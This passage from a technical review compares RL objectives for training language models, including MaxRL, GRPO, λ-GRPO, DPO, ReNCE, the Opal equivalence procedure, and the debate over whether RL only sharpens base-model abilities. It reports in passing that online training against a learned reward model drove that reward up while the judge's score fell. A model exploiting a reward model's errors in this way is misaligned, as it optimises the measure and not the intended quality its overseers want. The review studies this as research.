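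Given 4,096 attempts per question on AIME 2025, the MaxRL model solved 27 of the 30 questions at least once, while the GRPO model and the untrained model each solved 23. The MaxRL model was the only one to solve three of the questions, which it answered correctly a total of 15 times in more than 12,000 attempts. There is a separate dispute about whether such results mean that RL adds abilities.

### Is the logarithm special?

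GRPO gives hard questions less weight than MaxRL does and gives easy ones extra weight. To separate these differences, Tajwar and colleagues tried h(p) = √p, whose weight of 1/(2√p) resembles GRPO's on hard questions but doesn't rise on easy ones. MaxRL beat this objective by about 20 points at pass@2048 on GSM8K and matched or beat it on the mathematics benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter model. The emphasis on hard questions therefore seems to matter, and removing GRPO's extra weight on easy ones is not enough.

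None of the alternatives they tried favours hard questions more than log p does. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) defines a family of objectives with weight p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives REINFORCE and γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood. Values of γ above 1 put even more weight on rare successes but make updates noisier. In Zheng's theoretical analysis, the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, how easily each question's pass rate can change, and the noise, so γ = 1 is "not a universal optimum".

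Zheng also warns that changing the weights changes the size of the updates. If two objectives use the same learning rate, the one that looks better may only be taking bigger steps. Optimisers such as Adam reduce this problem because they largely cancel any change of scale that is the same for every question. Still, Tajwar and colleagues report searching over learning rates only for ImageNet, and MaxRL had larger gradients than GRPO in the Qwen3 runs.

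The number of samples is another confounder. On GSM8K, raising it from 1 to 128 per question improved MaxRL's pass@2048 by almost 30 points, but extra samples also reduce noise. Davis and Recht's recipe would allow a cleaner test that uses 128 samples in every run and changes only the weights.

### Where the two papers part

Whether h matters in practice depends on whether training reaches the optimum. Davis and Recht argue that h is superfluous, assuming an expressive model and perfect maximisation. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, no method came close to solving every problem, so h could affect the result. Their findings show that the theorem about shared optima is a poor guide to choosing an algorithm for models and training runs like these, though they do not refute the theorem.

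The papers also disagree about whether log p should be called maximum likelihood. Davis and Recht think that interpretation is natural only when a question has a single correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues count all the ways of writing the same final answer as one answer, so most mathematics problems meet this condition. MaxRL also did very well on mazes with several valid routes, which don't meet the condition, so its success doesn't depend on the interpretation.

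Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *CurveRL*. The classical guarantees for maximum likelihood assume that the data come from a fixed source, whereas in RL the policy generates its own data and changes as it learns. This objection is weaker when the questions and their correct answers are fixed, because the policy's samples are then used only to estimate p. But the guarantees concern how accurately a model estimates an unknown distribution. The choice of h determines whether limited training goes to hard questions or easy ones, and the guarantees give no basis for making that choice.

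### Later comparisons

*CurveRL* proposes weighting each question based on how its pass rate ranks among those of all the other questions, instead of on the pass rate alone. The paper reports consistently better results than GRPO and other baselines, and uses the practical form of MaxRL in its comparisons. If these results hold up, no fixed h is best, because the right weight for a question changes as the model improves on other questions.

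*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to graded rewards between 0 and 1. The method picks a threshold at random, treats any reward above it as a success and maximises the average log-probability of success. With right-or-wrong rewards, every threshold gives log p, so the method reduces to MaxRL. On a task of making programs run faster, its best of 1,024 attempts achieved a 7.7-fold speed-up, while GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the original program. MaxRL has thus led to a further *new method*, but the work comes from Tajwar's own group, so it is not an independent replication.

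All these formulas assume that the answers come from the policy being trained. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They saved the answers from a MaxRL run and applied the same updates, in the same order, to a fresh copy of the starting model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first, then fell to nearly zero within 100 steps. Small numerical errors make the copy differ from the original, so the saved answers no longer come from the policy being trained. Subtracting the mean reward then changes the average update and pushes the copy further from the original, and the update no longer follows the gradient of any of the functions h above.

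Two comparisons from late 2026 change too many things at once to show which h is best. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found that GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than fine-tuning on the correct answers from rejection sampling, using the same prompts. This gap may not count against log p, because such fine-tuning learns nothing from wrong answers, whereas MaxRL lowers their probability. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) compared MaxRL with RLOO for agents running a simulated business, but gave MaxRL a right-or-wrong reward and RLOO a reward in dollars. In the RLOO runs, a single crash could cost so much that every mediocre run in the same group looked good by comparison. This problem comes from the reward scale and would arise whatever the merits of log p.

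## GRPO as step-by-step reward and as pairwise comparison

Sullivan and Koller describe GRPO as a process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer. Wu and colleagues describe it as DPO, which compares whole answers. The two descriptions are compatible because both come from rearranging the same sum. Without clipping and the KL penalty, a GRPO update is the sum of each answer's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. Grouping the terms by the openings that answers share gives rewards for steps, and grouping them into pairs of one right and one wrong answer gives comparisons.

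### Rewards for shared openings

Sullivan and Koller use an example with six answers, in which each letter is a token. Answers 3, 4 and 5 all begin with JKL. Answer 3 continues with M, while answers 4 and 5 continue with NQ and then diverge. Answers 1 and 2 share a different opening, and answer 6 shares no opening with the others. These overlaps form a tree. Its root is the whole group, each branch is a set of answers with a common opening, and each leaf is a single answer. A step is the text between one branching point and the next.

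Suppose answer 3 gets a reward of 1, answers 4 and 5 get 0, and the other three get 0.5, so the group's mean reward is 0.42.

| Step | Answers containing it | Their average reward | Their average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| JKL | 3, 4, 5 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| NQ | 4, 5 | 0 | −1.21 |
| M | 3 | 1 | +1.70 |

(The paper has −0.22 for JKL because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

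GRPO gives every token of answer 3 an advantage of +1.70 and every token of answers 4 and 5 an advantage of −1.21. All three answers open with the same text, JKL, so its gradient is the same in each, and the three advantages add up to 3 × (−0.24). GRPO therefore treats JKL exactly as if a process reward model had scored it with the average reward of the answers that begin with it.

The proof assumes that every token in the group counts equally, as in common software, whereas the original GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length. It also assumes only one update per batch, so that the clipping rule never applies. Under these assumptions, the two losses are equal for every group and two runs with the same random seed would give the same model, so the theorem by itself is a relabelling.

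The step rewards would be trivial if answers rarely shared openings, so Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and built the tree for every group. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers had no branches between the root and the leaves, and none of the 1,100 groups of 36 did. This test is easy to pass, because two of the six answers need to share only one extra token to make a branch. The proportion of tokens inside shared openings rose sharply during training, as the answers became more alike. Tokens outside shared openings still get the reward for the whole answer. Unlike the implicit process rewards from DPO, which a trained model supplies for every token, these step rewards are only averages of the rewards for whole answers.

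### Is the frequency weighting a flaw?

The update counts JKL three times because three answers contain it. Sullivan and Koller consider this a flaw. If a common step has an above-average reward, the extra weight makes it even more common, which discourages exploration. If its reward is below average, as with JKL, the extra weight reduces the probability of an opening that led to the best answer in the group.

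However, every unbiased policy gradient has this weighting. The gradient of the average reward is a sum over all possible steps of

(probability of producing the step) × (average reward after it − baseline) × ∇log π(step).

The fraction of sampled answers that contain a step estimates the first factor. Lowering the probability of JKL is also correct for the current policy, because its answers average a reward of 0.33 after JKL and 0.42 overall.

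Sullivan and Koller say that the update makes answer 3 less likely overall, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the policy's probabilities match the proportions in the group, and the policy can adjust each choice separately. Per unit of step size, a small GRPO update then changes the log-probability of the opening JKL by −0.57 and that of M after JKL by +2.59, so answer 3 becomes more likely. In a real network, the choices share parameters, so the result could differ.

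Their modified algorithm, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers in the group that share it, so each distinct step counts once. In the example, the two changes become −0.27 and +2.05. λ-GRPO still pushes against JKL, though about half as strongly as GRPO, and they acknowledge that it only lessens this part of the problem.

Removing the weighting also means the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. Suppose the group's mean reward is 0.5 and, after a promising opening, the policy chooses one continuation 90% of the time, earning 1, and another 10% of the time, earning 0.9. GRPO makes the better continuation more likely, but λ-GRPO makes it less likely when the group is large. If the mean stayed at 0.5, the better continuation would settle at about 56%, where the two probabilities are proportional to how far each reward exceeds the mean (0.5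 and 0.4). λ-GRPO thus gives up some reward to keep several good continuations in use, much like the earlier proposal to divide each reward by the probability of its outcome.

### Tests of λ-GRPO

Sullivan and Koller designed a small task to show the problem. GPT-2 made four left-or-right choices, which gives 16 possible paths. One target path earned a reward of 1. The other paths that began with the same one or two choices earned a negative reward, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. When the negative reward is −1 and only the first choice is shared, that choice has a higher expected reward than the other only if the policy then follows the target path more than 85% of the time. A policy choosing at random would follow it 12.5% of the time, so it is likely to stop making the correct first choice before it has learned the rest of the path.

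The table shows how often the policy took the target path in the last 50 of 250 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| Shared choices | Negative reward | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

This is a *prediction supported*. In the setting with the largest gap, the GRPO runs found the target path early and then dropped it, as the argument implies. But the advantage disappeared at a learning rate five times higher, where both algorithms failed in every setting. The experiment did not include an entropy bonus, which might also have kept the opening in use.

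The evidence from real benchmarks is weaker. Sullivan and Koller trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion, each with and without a KL penalty, and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. Qwen averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO when trained without the penalty, and 57.4% and 53.9% when trained with it. Llama averaged about 10% or less throughout. In all four settings, λ-GRPO reached a higher peak on validation problems, and in fewer steps.

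In 13 of λ-GRPO's 15 wins over GRPO, the error bars overlap or touch. The other two wins, the clearest ones, came from a setting in which GRPO training had lowered Qwen's MATH-500 score from 83.0% to 76.6%. λ-GRPO is a new method, but it needs testing on larger models with several runs per setting.

### Why two answers might be enough

Wu and colleagues call a loss contrastive if its gradient makes good answers more likely and bad answers less likely, whatever the weights. Both GRPO and DPO fit this definition. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) object that the definition is too permissive to specify an objective.

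A theorem in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) makes the connection more precise. If a group of K answers has m right and n wrong, the GRPO update is

1/(K√(mn)) × Σ (∇log π(right) − ∇log π(wrong)), summed over all right–wrong pairs.

DPO's update multiplies the same bracketed term by a different positive weight. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two answers, while GRPO's depends only on how many answers were right. If a right and a wrong answer start with the same tokens, the gradients of those tokens cancel inside the bracket, so the pairwise description is consistent with the step-by-step one.

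Since DPO learns from one pair at a time, Wu and colleagues inferred that GRPO should work with only two answers per question. The usual view was that GRPO needs a large group, often 16, to estimate the mean and standard deviation accurately. With two answers, the advantages are +1 and −1 if exactly one is right, and zero otherwise. On a question with pass rate p, a right answer gets +1 only when the other answer is wrong, so its expected advantage is 1 − p. Similarly, a wrong answer's expected advantage is −p. Subtracting a perfect baseline, p, from the reward would give the same values.

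Two-sample GRPO therefore follows the gradient of the plain pass rate, as REINFORCE does, instead of the gradient of the arcsine function that large groups give. With right-or-wrong rewards, it is also identical to two-sample RLOO, because subtracting the other answer's reward from each answer's own gives the same +1, −1 or 0.

Wu and colleagues compared group sizes of 2 and 16 on mathematics. Accuracy in the table is the mean score over 32 attempts per question, averaged across five benchmarks.

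| Model and training data | Untrained | 2 answers | 16 answers | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 / 17.7 |

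Training with two answers per prompt generated an eighth as many answers as training with 16 and took about a fifth of the time. It scored lower in 19 of the 25 comparisons, usually by a small margin, but its average gain was about 94% as large. The two versions also had similar training curves on geometry problems with images and on coding. The inference that two answers are nearly enough counts as a *prediction supported*.

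The result suggests that averaging over shared openings within a group contributes little. In a group of two, any shared opening belongs to both answers, so its average advantage is zero and it provides no step reward, yet training lost little. The result does not show that GRPO works because it resembles DPO, since ordinary policy-gradient theory also implies that two answers give the right direction on average and that using more questions per batch can offset the extra noise.

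Small groups have the most trouble with hard questions. At a pass rate of 1%, a pair contains one right and one wrong answer about 2% of the time, while a group of 16 contains at least one of each about 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that visiting each question more often makes up for this. They assume the same total number of answers, but their main experiment gave the two-sample runs only an eighth as many. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends larger groups for hard problems, since two answers often both fail when the pass rate is below 10%. Another remedy is to sample again whenever both answers in a pair are right or both are wrong. In a longer run on MATH, two-sample GRPO with this resampling scored higher than 16-sample GRPO and took less time.

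### Later contrastive methods

Zhang and Stratos turned the contrast into an explicit classification problem. Their method, ReNCE, samples eight answers and separates those with the highest reward from the rest. It then trains the policy to pick each good answer out from among the bad ones, with scores based on log(π/π_old), where π_old is the policy that wrote the answers. They compared it with GRPO, with DAPO (a refined version of GRPO), and with DPO on freshly sampled pairs, starting from Qwen3-4B:

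| Method | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.4% | 32.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO on fresh pairs | 57.8% | 37.5% | 31.7% |
| GRPO | 60.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| DAPO | 61.8% | 49.2% | 35.8% |
| ReNCE | 63.0% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

If GRPO were equivalent to DPO in practice, the second and third rows should have similar scores. GRPO's average is 2.5 points higher, but all of that difference comes from the two AIME competitions, which have only 30 questions each. DPO was slightly ahead on the other four benchmarks, so this experiment doesn't settle whether the two methods are equivalent in practice. ReNCE's lead is hard to attribute to its loss function, because it trains only on questions where at least half the sampled answers fall short of the best reward, and this filter helped it considerably.

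*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) also starts from the sum over right–wrong pairs. It notes that GRPO scores each answer without using the content of the others. During training, its method computes the probability of a right answer with the wrong answers in the prompt, and the probability of a wrong answer with the right ones in the prompt. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points, with larger gains for weaker models.

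Yao et al., in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, reinterpret the same family of algorithms as off-policy methods, which can train on answers that the current policy did not generate. They derive two rules from this: limit how far each update moves the policy, and deliberately shape the training data.

### Two meanings of "the same"

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* introduces a procedure, Opal, for deciding whether two losses are equivalent. It covers losses built from *margins*, where a margin is the amount by which one answer's score exceeds another's. A method may add terms to the margin, multiply it by a weight, or apply a function such as log σ. Opal checks three conditions:

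1. Every added term is a difference between two answers' scores. The margins of A over B, B over C and C over A must then sum to zero.
2. The weight depends only on the prompt.
3. The function always increases or always decreases.

If all three conditions hold, Opal rewrites the loss in a canonical form, and two methods with the same form count as equivalent. If any condition fails, Opal returns a counterexample.

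Of 33 methods, 25 reduced to 14 different forms. Ten of those methods, including DPO, shared one form. GRPO failed the second condition. In the earlier example, adding two worse answers to the group reduces one pair's margin from 2.0 to 0.89 (0.91 without rounding). Four other methods failed, and three, including PPO, were outside Opal's scope because they don't use margins between pairs.

This does not contradict Wu and colleagues, whose looser standard allows any weights. GRPO's weight, 1/(K√(mn)), changes with the group. When two pairs push a shared parameter in opposite directions, their weights determine which way it moves, so two methods can use the same pairs and still train the model differently.

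Opal's counterexample does not apply to two-sample GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, where every right–wrong pair has a margin of exactly 2. Graded rewards cause a different failure. If three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 are compared two at a time, each answer beats any lower-reward answer by 2. This violates the first condition, because the first answer beats the third by 2 instead of 4, the sum of the other two margins.

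### A preference cycle

Opal equates nine methods with DPO, including Nash-MD, which comes from game theory. Nash-MD looks for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Preference cycles are a good test of the claimed equivalence because Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent them.

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time, and the data contain all three pairs equally often. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum for any table of preferences, even cyclic ones like these. Each answer wins half its comparisons, so DPO gives all three the same implicit reward and leaves the policy at the reference model's probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. But a policy that always answers C would beat that policy 62% of the time, mainly because C usually beats A, so DPO's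 optimum is not an equilibrium.

The difference remains under a KL penalty. With this penalty, each player's best policy is π_ref exp(w/β)/Z, where w is an answer's chance of beating the opponent's answer. At equilibrium, both players use the same policy.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, at any β | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Equilibrium with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Equilibrium without a penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

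Opal's definition of equivalence requires only that two methods rank answers in the same order, but DPO and the penalised equilibrium don't do so here. DPO ranks all three answers equally, while the penalised equilibrium gives C the highest implicit reward, followed by A and then B.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* introduces the mistake before Opal runs, by writing Nash-MD's loss in terms of Bradley–Terry comparisons, which rule out cycles. If the margins were the log-odds of people's actual choices, they would sum to 3 log 9, or about 6.6, around the cycle, and Opal would return a counterexample. Opal's result for Nash-MD therefore holds only for a version of the method that assumes every answer has a score.

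### A framework for controlled comparisons

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, used a unification mainly to design experiments. Their framework trains the policy so that the difference in implicit reward between two answers matches the difference in a target reward. Existing methods correspond to different targets and different measures of the mismatch:

- DPO measures the mismatch with a KL divergence between predicted choice probabilities and sets the target difference to infinity.
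- cDPO, which allows for wrong labels, uses the same divergence with a finite target. If it assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, the target is log 9, or about 2.2.
- IPO uses squared error and a fixed target.
- RLOO uses squared error on fresh answers, with each answer's reward measured relative to the average of the others.

Opal puts DPO and cDPO in the same class, and the two methods rank answers in the same order but have different optima. For a pair that people always judge the same way, DPO increases the margin indefinitely, while cDPO stops at 2.2.

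The RLOO case is less obvious. For answer k, with implicit reward r̂ and target reward r, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to

(r̂_k − r_k) − average of (r̂_j − r_j) over the other answers.

Since r − r̂ is the reward after the KL penalty, reducing this error gives exactly the RLOO update.

Because all these methods fit in one framework, Sun and colleagues could change one choice at a time. A large reward model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so that differences between benchmarks and human preferences couldn't obscure the comparison. The table shows how often this reward model preferred the trained Llama models' answers to those of the models before preference training.

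| Method | Answers per prompt | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2 | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline, KL divergence | 2 | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Offline, KL divergence | 4 | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Offline, squared error | 2 | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Offline, squared error | 4 | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| Online, KL divergence | 4 | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, squared error (RLOO) | 4 | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online, KL divergence, learned reward | 4 | 57.3% | 52.9% |
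| Online, squared error, learned reward | 4 | 57.3% | 52.6% |

Using four answers instead of two made no consistent difference, which fits the results for two-sample GRPO. But offline, KL divergence and squared error produced models of different quality, even though both are zero for the same policy when the judge's rewards are the target. The same happened with the f-divergences, which also share an optimum.

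The framework also led to a new method, online training with the KL divergence. Its advantage over RLOO was negligible on the 8-billion-parameter model and 7 points on the larger one. However, Sun and colleagues were able to do only one final run of each method at the larger size.

Online training beat offline training in every matched comparison when it used the judge's own scores. With a reward model learned from the preference data, online training did much worse than offline DPO, because the learned reward kept rising while the judge's score fell. Swamy and colleagues, however, found that online training helped even with a learned reward. Their policy generated its new answers in a single batch before the update, which probably gave it less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

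## RL as sharpening and steering as belief updating

The two reinterpretations in this section are claims about how trained models behave, so a measurement can refute them, unlike the theorems that most of the earlier reinterpretations rest on. The first claim is that RL on checkable answers only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give. The second is that prompts and *activation steering*, which adds a vector to a model's internal state, both work by changing how strongly the model believes something.

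### What sharpening predicts

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) try to explain how a model can improve by training on its own judgments, without outside feedback. They define *sharpening* as any process that shifts probability towards the answers that the base model (the model before this training) scores highly. The simplest score is log π_ref(y), the log-probability the base model gives to the whole answer.

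Sharpening adds no information, but it can help because a model can easily compute the probability of a given answer even when finding its most probable answer is intractable. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step.

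RL on checkable answers takes its rewards from a checker, so it is not sharpening in this strict sense. Karan and Du describe a broader hypothesis, that the distribution after RL is a sharper version of the base model's and does not favour reasoning that the base model was unlikely to produce. If this is right, the base model should catch up with the RL model on pass@k as k grows. For example, suppose RL raises the pass rate on a problem from 2% to 50%. Given 256 attempts, the base model would still produce at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time, nearly matching the RL model.

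The prediction needs a stated value of k, the number of attempts. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so with enough attempts any model would eventually solve any problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. "Could already give" therefore has to mean "would give within some realistic number of attempts".

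Whether the base model only catches up with the sharpened model or overtakes it depends on the kind of sharpening. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, every correct answer becomes more probable relative to every wrong one, so no pass rate falls and the base model can at best draw level. The power distribution instead favours the answers that are most probable under the base model, whether or not they are correct. If a problem has one right answer with probability 0.3 and one wrong answer with probability 0.7, raising the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalising leaves the right answer with 0.03. Pass@10 then falls from 0.97 to 0.28.

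### The crossover at large k

Yue and colleagues compared base models with RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. In mathematics, this usually happened when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the AIME 2024 competition, a base model also solved nearly every problem that its RL-trained version solved.

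Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The crossover also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible.

A comparison with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the test stricter by showing that pass@k can detect an expansion of what a model can solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k. Pass@k detected no such expansion in these RL runs.

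Their evidence that the base model could have written the RL-trained model's solutions is weaker. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over tokens. On 16 answers to each of two problems, the base model's perplexity was no higher for the RL-trained model's answers than for its own answers. But an average can hide a few decisive tokens that the base model would rarely choose. Suppose the base model gives ten tokens in a 500-token solution a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of nearly 1. This raises the solution's perplexity by only 15% but lowers the probability of the whole solution by a factor of 10^30.

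One result contradicts the idea that RL reaches the KL-penalised optimum, where no pass rate should fall below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Something else in training must be reducing pass rates on some problems, perhaps interference between problems that share parameters.

Yue and colleagues proposed their hypothesis to explain these curves, so the curves don't count as a novel prediction. They also tested particular training recipes on models of at most 32 billion parameters, and left open whether models trained with more RL would eventually beat the base model. Their results therefore don't establish a limit for larger models or longer training.

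### Longer training and correct reasoning

One reply is that the RL runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained for longer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the ProRL researchers found new reasoning patterns after RL, along with some loss in pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the model had explored much.

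Wen and colleagues argue that pass@k is the wrong measure, because base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Their alternative, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct. They also prove that if correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does, GRPO favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

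For example, suppose 20% of a model's attempts contain correct reasoning and the rest contain faulty reasoning. Attempts with correct reasoning reach the right answer 90% of the time, and those with faulty reasoning reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.42. In a large group, the expected advantage is about +0.97 for an attempt with correct reasoning and about −0.24 for one with faulty reasoning.

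The theorem is compatible with sharpening, since GRPO may be reinforcing correct reasoning that the base model already produces. The measurements are harder to reconcile with it. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model with its RL-trained version, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning and checking some of its verdicts by hand. The RL-trained version led on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024, so the base model trailed even with 1,024 chances to reason correctly.

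However, faulty reasoning cannot explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues also observed the crossover in programming, and when they checked by hand, they found sound reasoning for most of the hard problems the base model solved.

### Newer tests

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how RL can teach a model to solve new problems while its average pass@k falls. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass rate is probably near 1/8. At 1/8, pass@256 is within about 10^−15 of 1. More training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on a few favoured solutions.

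A 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number that the base model had solved became unsolvable within 256 attempts.

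When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This result led to Bayesian Boundary Gating, a method that puts nearly all its weight on problems with few or no successes. On AIME 2025, it reached a pass@256 of 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. The gain over the base model amounts to three of the 30 problems. On the other three benchmarks, the method stayed within half a point of the base model.

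These results show that a falling average does not imply that RL taught nothing new. They are weaker evidence that the newly solved problems were beyond the base model. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of those problems on rare occasions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly traces the losses to problems that the base model solves unreliably, where repeated attempts would have succeeded.

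The training objective also affects whether the base model catches up with the trained one. In the MaxRL experiments, the trained model still solved more AIME 2025 problems than its base model when each had 4,096 attempts per problem. This result makes sharpening a *prediction refuted* if it is read as a general rule that the base model catches up within a few thousand attempts, but sharpening still describes many GRPO runs well.

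Supporters can also read a rise in coverage as sharpening. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RL. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The simple version of the sharpening view predicted that pass@256 would not rise, yet they take these figures as proof that "the knowledge was already there". The high initial pass@256 supports this for most problems, but not for those behind the 2.4-point gain.

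Their other evidence does not depend on pass@k. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal state. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, with no clear improvement. RL evidently did not improve this small model's internal signal of when reasoning goes wrong.

### New answers from old steps

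Part of the dispute is about what it means for a model to "already" have a skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length, so improving single steps can make previously unreachable solutions reachable.

Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so even with 1,024 attempts it has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. If RL raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in 12% of attempts. RL has only sharpened the individual steps, but the base model cannot match that success rate with any practical number of attempts, k. Whether the training run counts as sharpening or as a new ability therefore depends on whether we measure steps or final answers.

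Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when RL can find such combinations. In their simplified setup, the skills are fixed and training only changes which skill the model uses at each step. Training on successful answers makes a skill more likely at a given step if using it there raises the chance of a correct final answer.

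If the right first step leads to success 6% of the time and the alternatives 2%, training reinforces the right step. But a poor base model might do the later steps so badly that the right first step succeeds only 1% of the time, while a shortcut succeeds 2% of the time by luck, and training then suppresses the right step. When the right steps have an advantage, Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the correct chain in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. Because the theory assumes fixed skills, it can't show whether RL creates new ones.

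### Sampling from a sharpened base model

The hypothesis also led to a new method. Karan and Du reasoned that if RL only sharpens the base model, one could define a sharpened distribution and sample from it without any training. Their method, power sampling, came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. On GPQA's science questions, it scored 38.9%, compared with 39.9% for the same model after GRPO.

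This shows that much of the accuracy was available without RL, but not that RL and power sampling do the same thing. On MATH500, GRPO's pass@k levelled off at large k, while power sampling beat GRPO at every k above 1 and did at least as well as ordinary sampling throughout. GRPO's answers also clustered tightly among those most likely under the base model, while power sampling's were more spread out. If GRPO had produced the same power distribution, the two should have matched on both measures.

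Power sampling helps only when the base model tends to give correct answers higher probability, which it may not do on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter base model on AIME 2025, where it scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for greedy decoding. On 90 problems from earlier years, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below greedy decoding. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer also rose from 12% to 22%. Later work mostly tries to reduce the computation the method requires. For example, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates resampling on points where the next-token prediction is uncertain.

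### Prompts and steering as changes of belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats two seemingly unrelated methods, putting examples in a model's prompt and steering its activations, as ways to change the model's belief in a hidden concept, such as "I am playing a psychopath". Both methods leave the model's weights fixed, whereas the Bayesian reading of KL-penalised training concerns changes to the weights.

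A steering vector is the average of the model's internal activations over inputs that show a behaviour, minus the average over inputs that show the opposite. Steering adds this vector, multiplied by m, to the activations at one layer while the model runs. A negative m pushes the model toward the opposite behaviour.

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a concept are its prior log-odds plus the evidence. The formula for the combined effect adds two assumptions:

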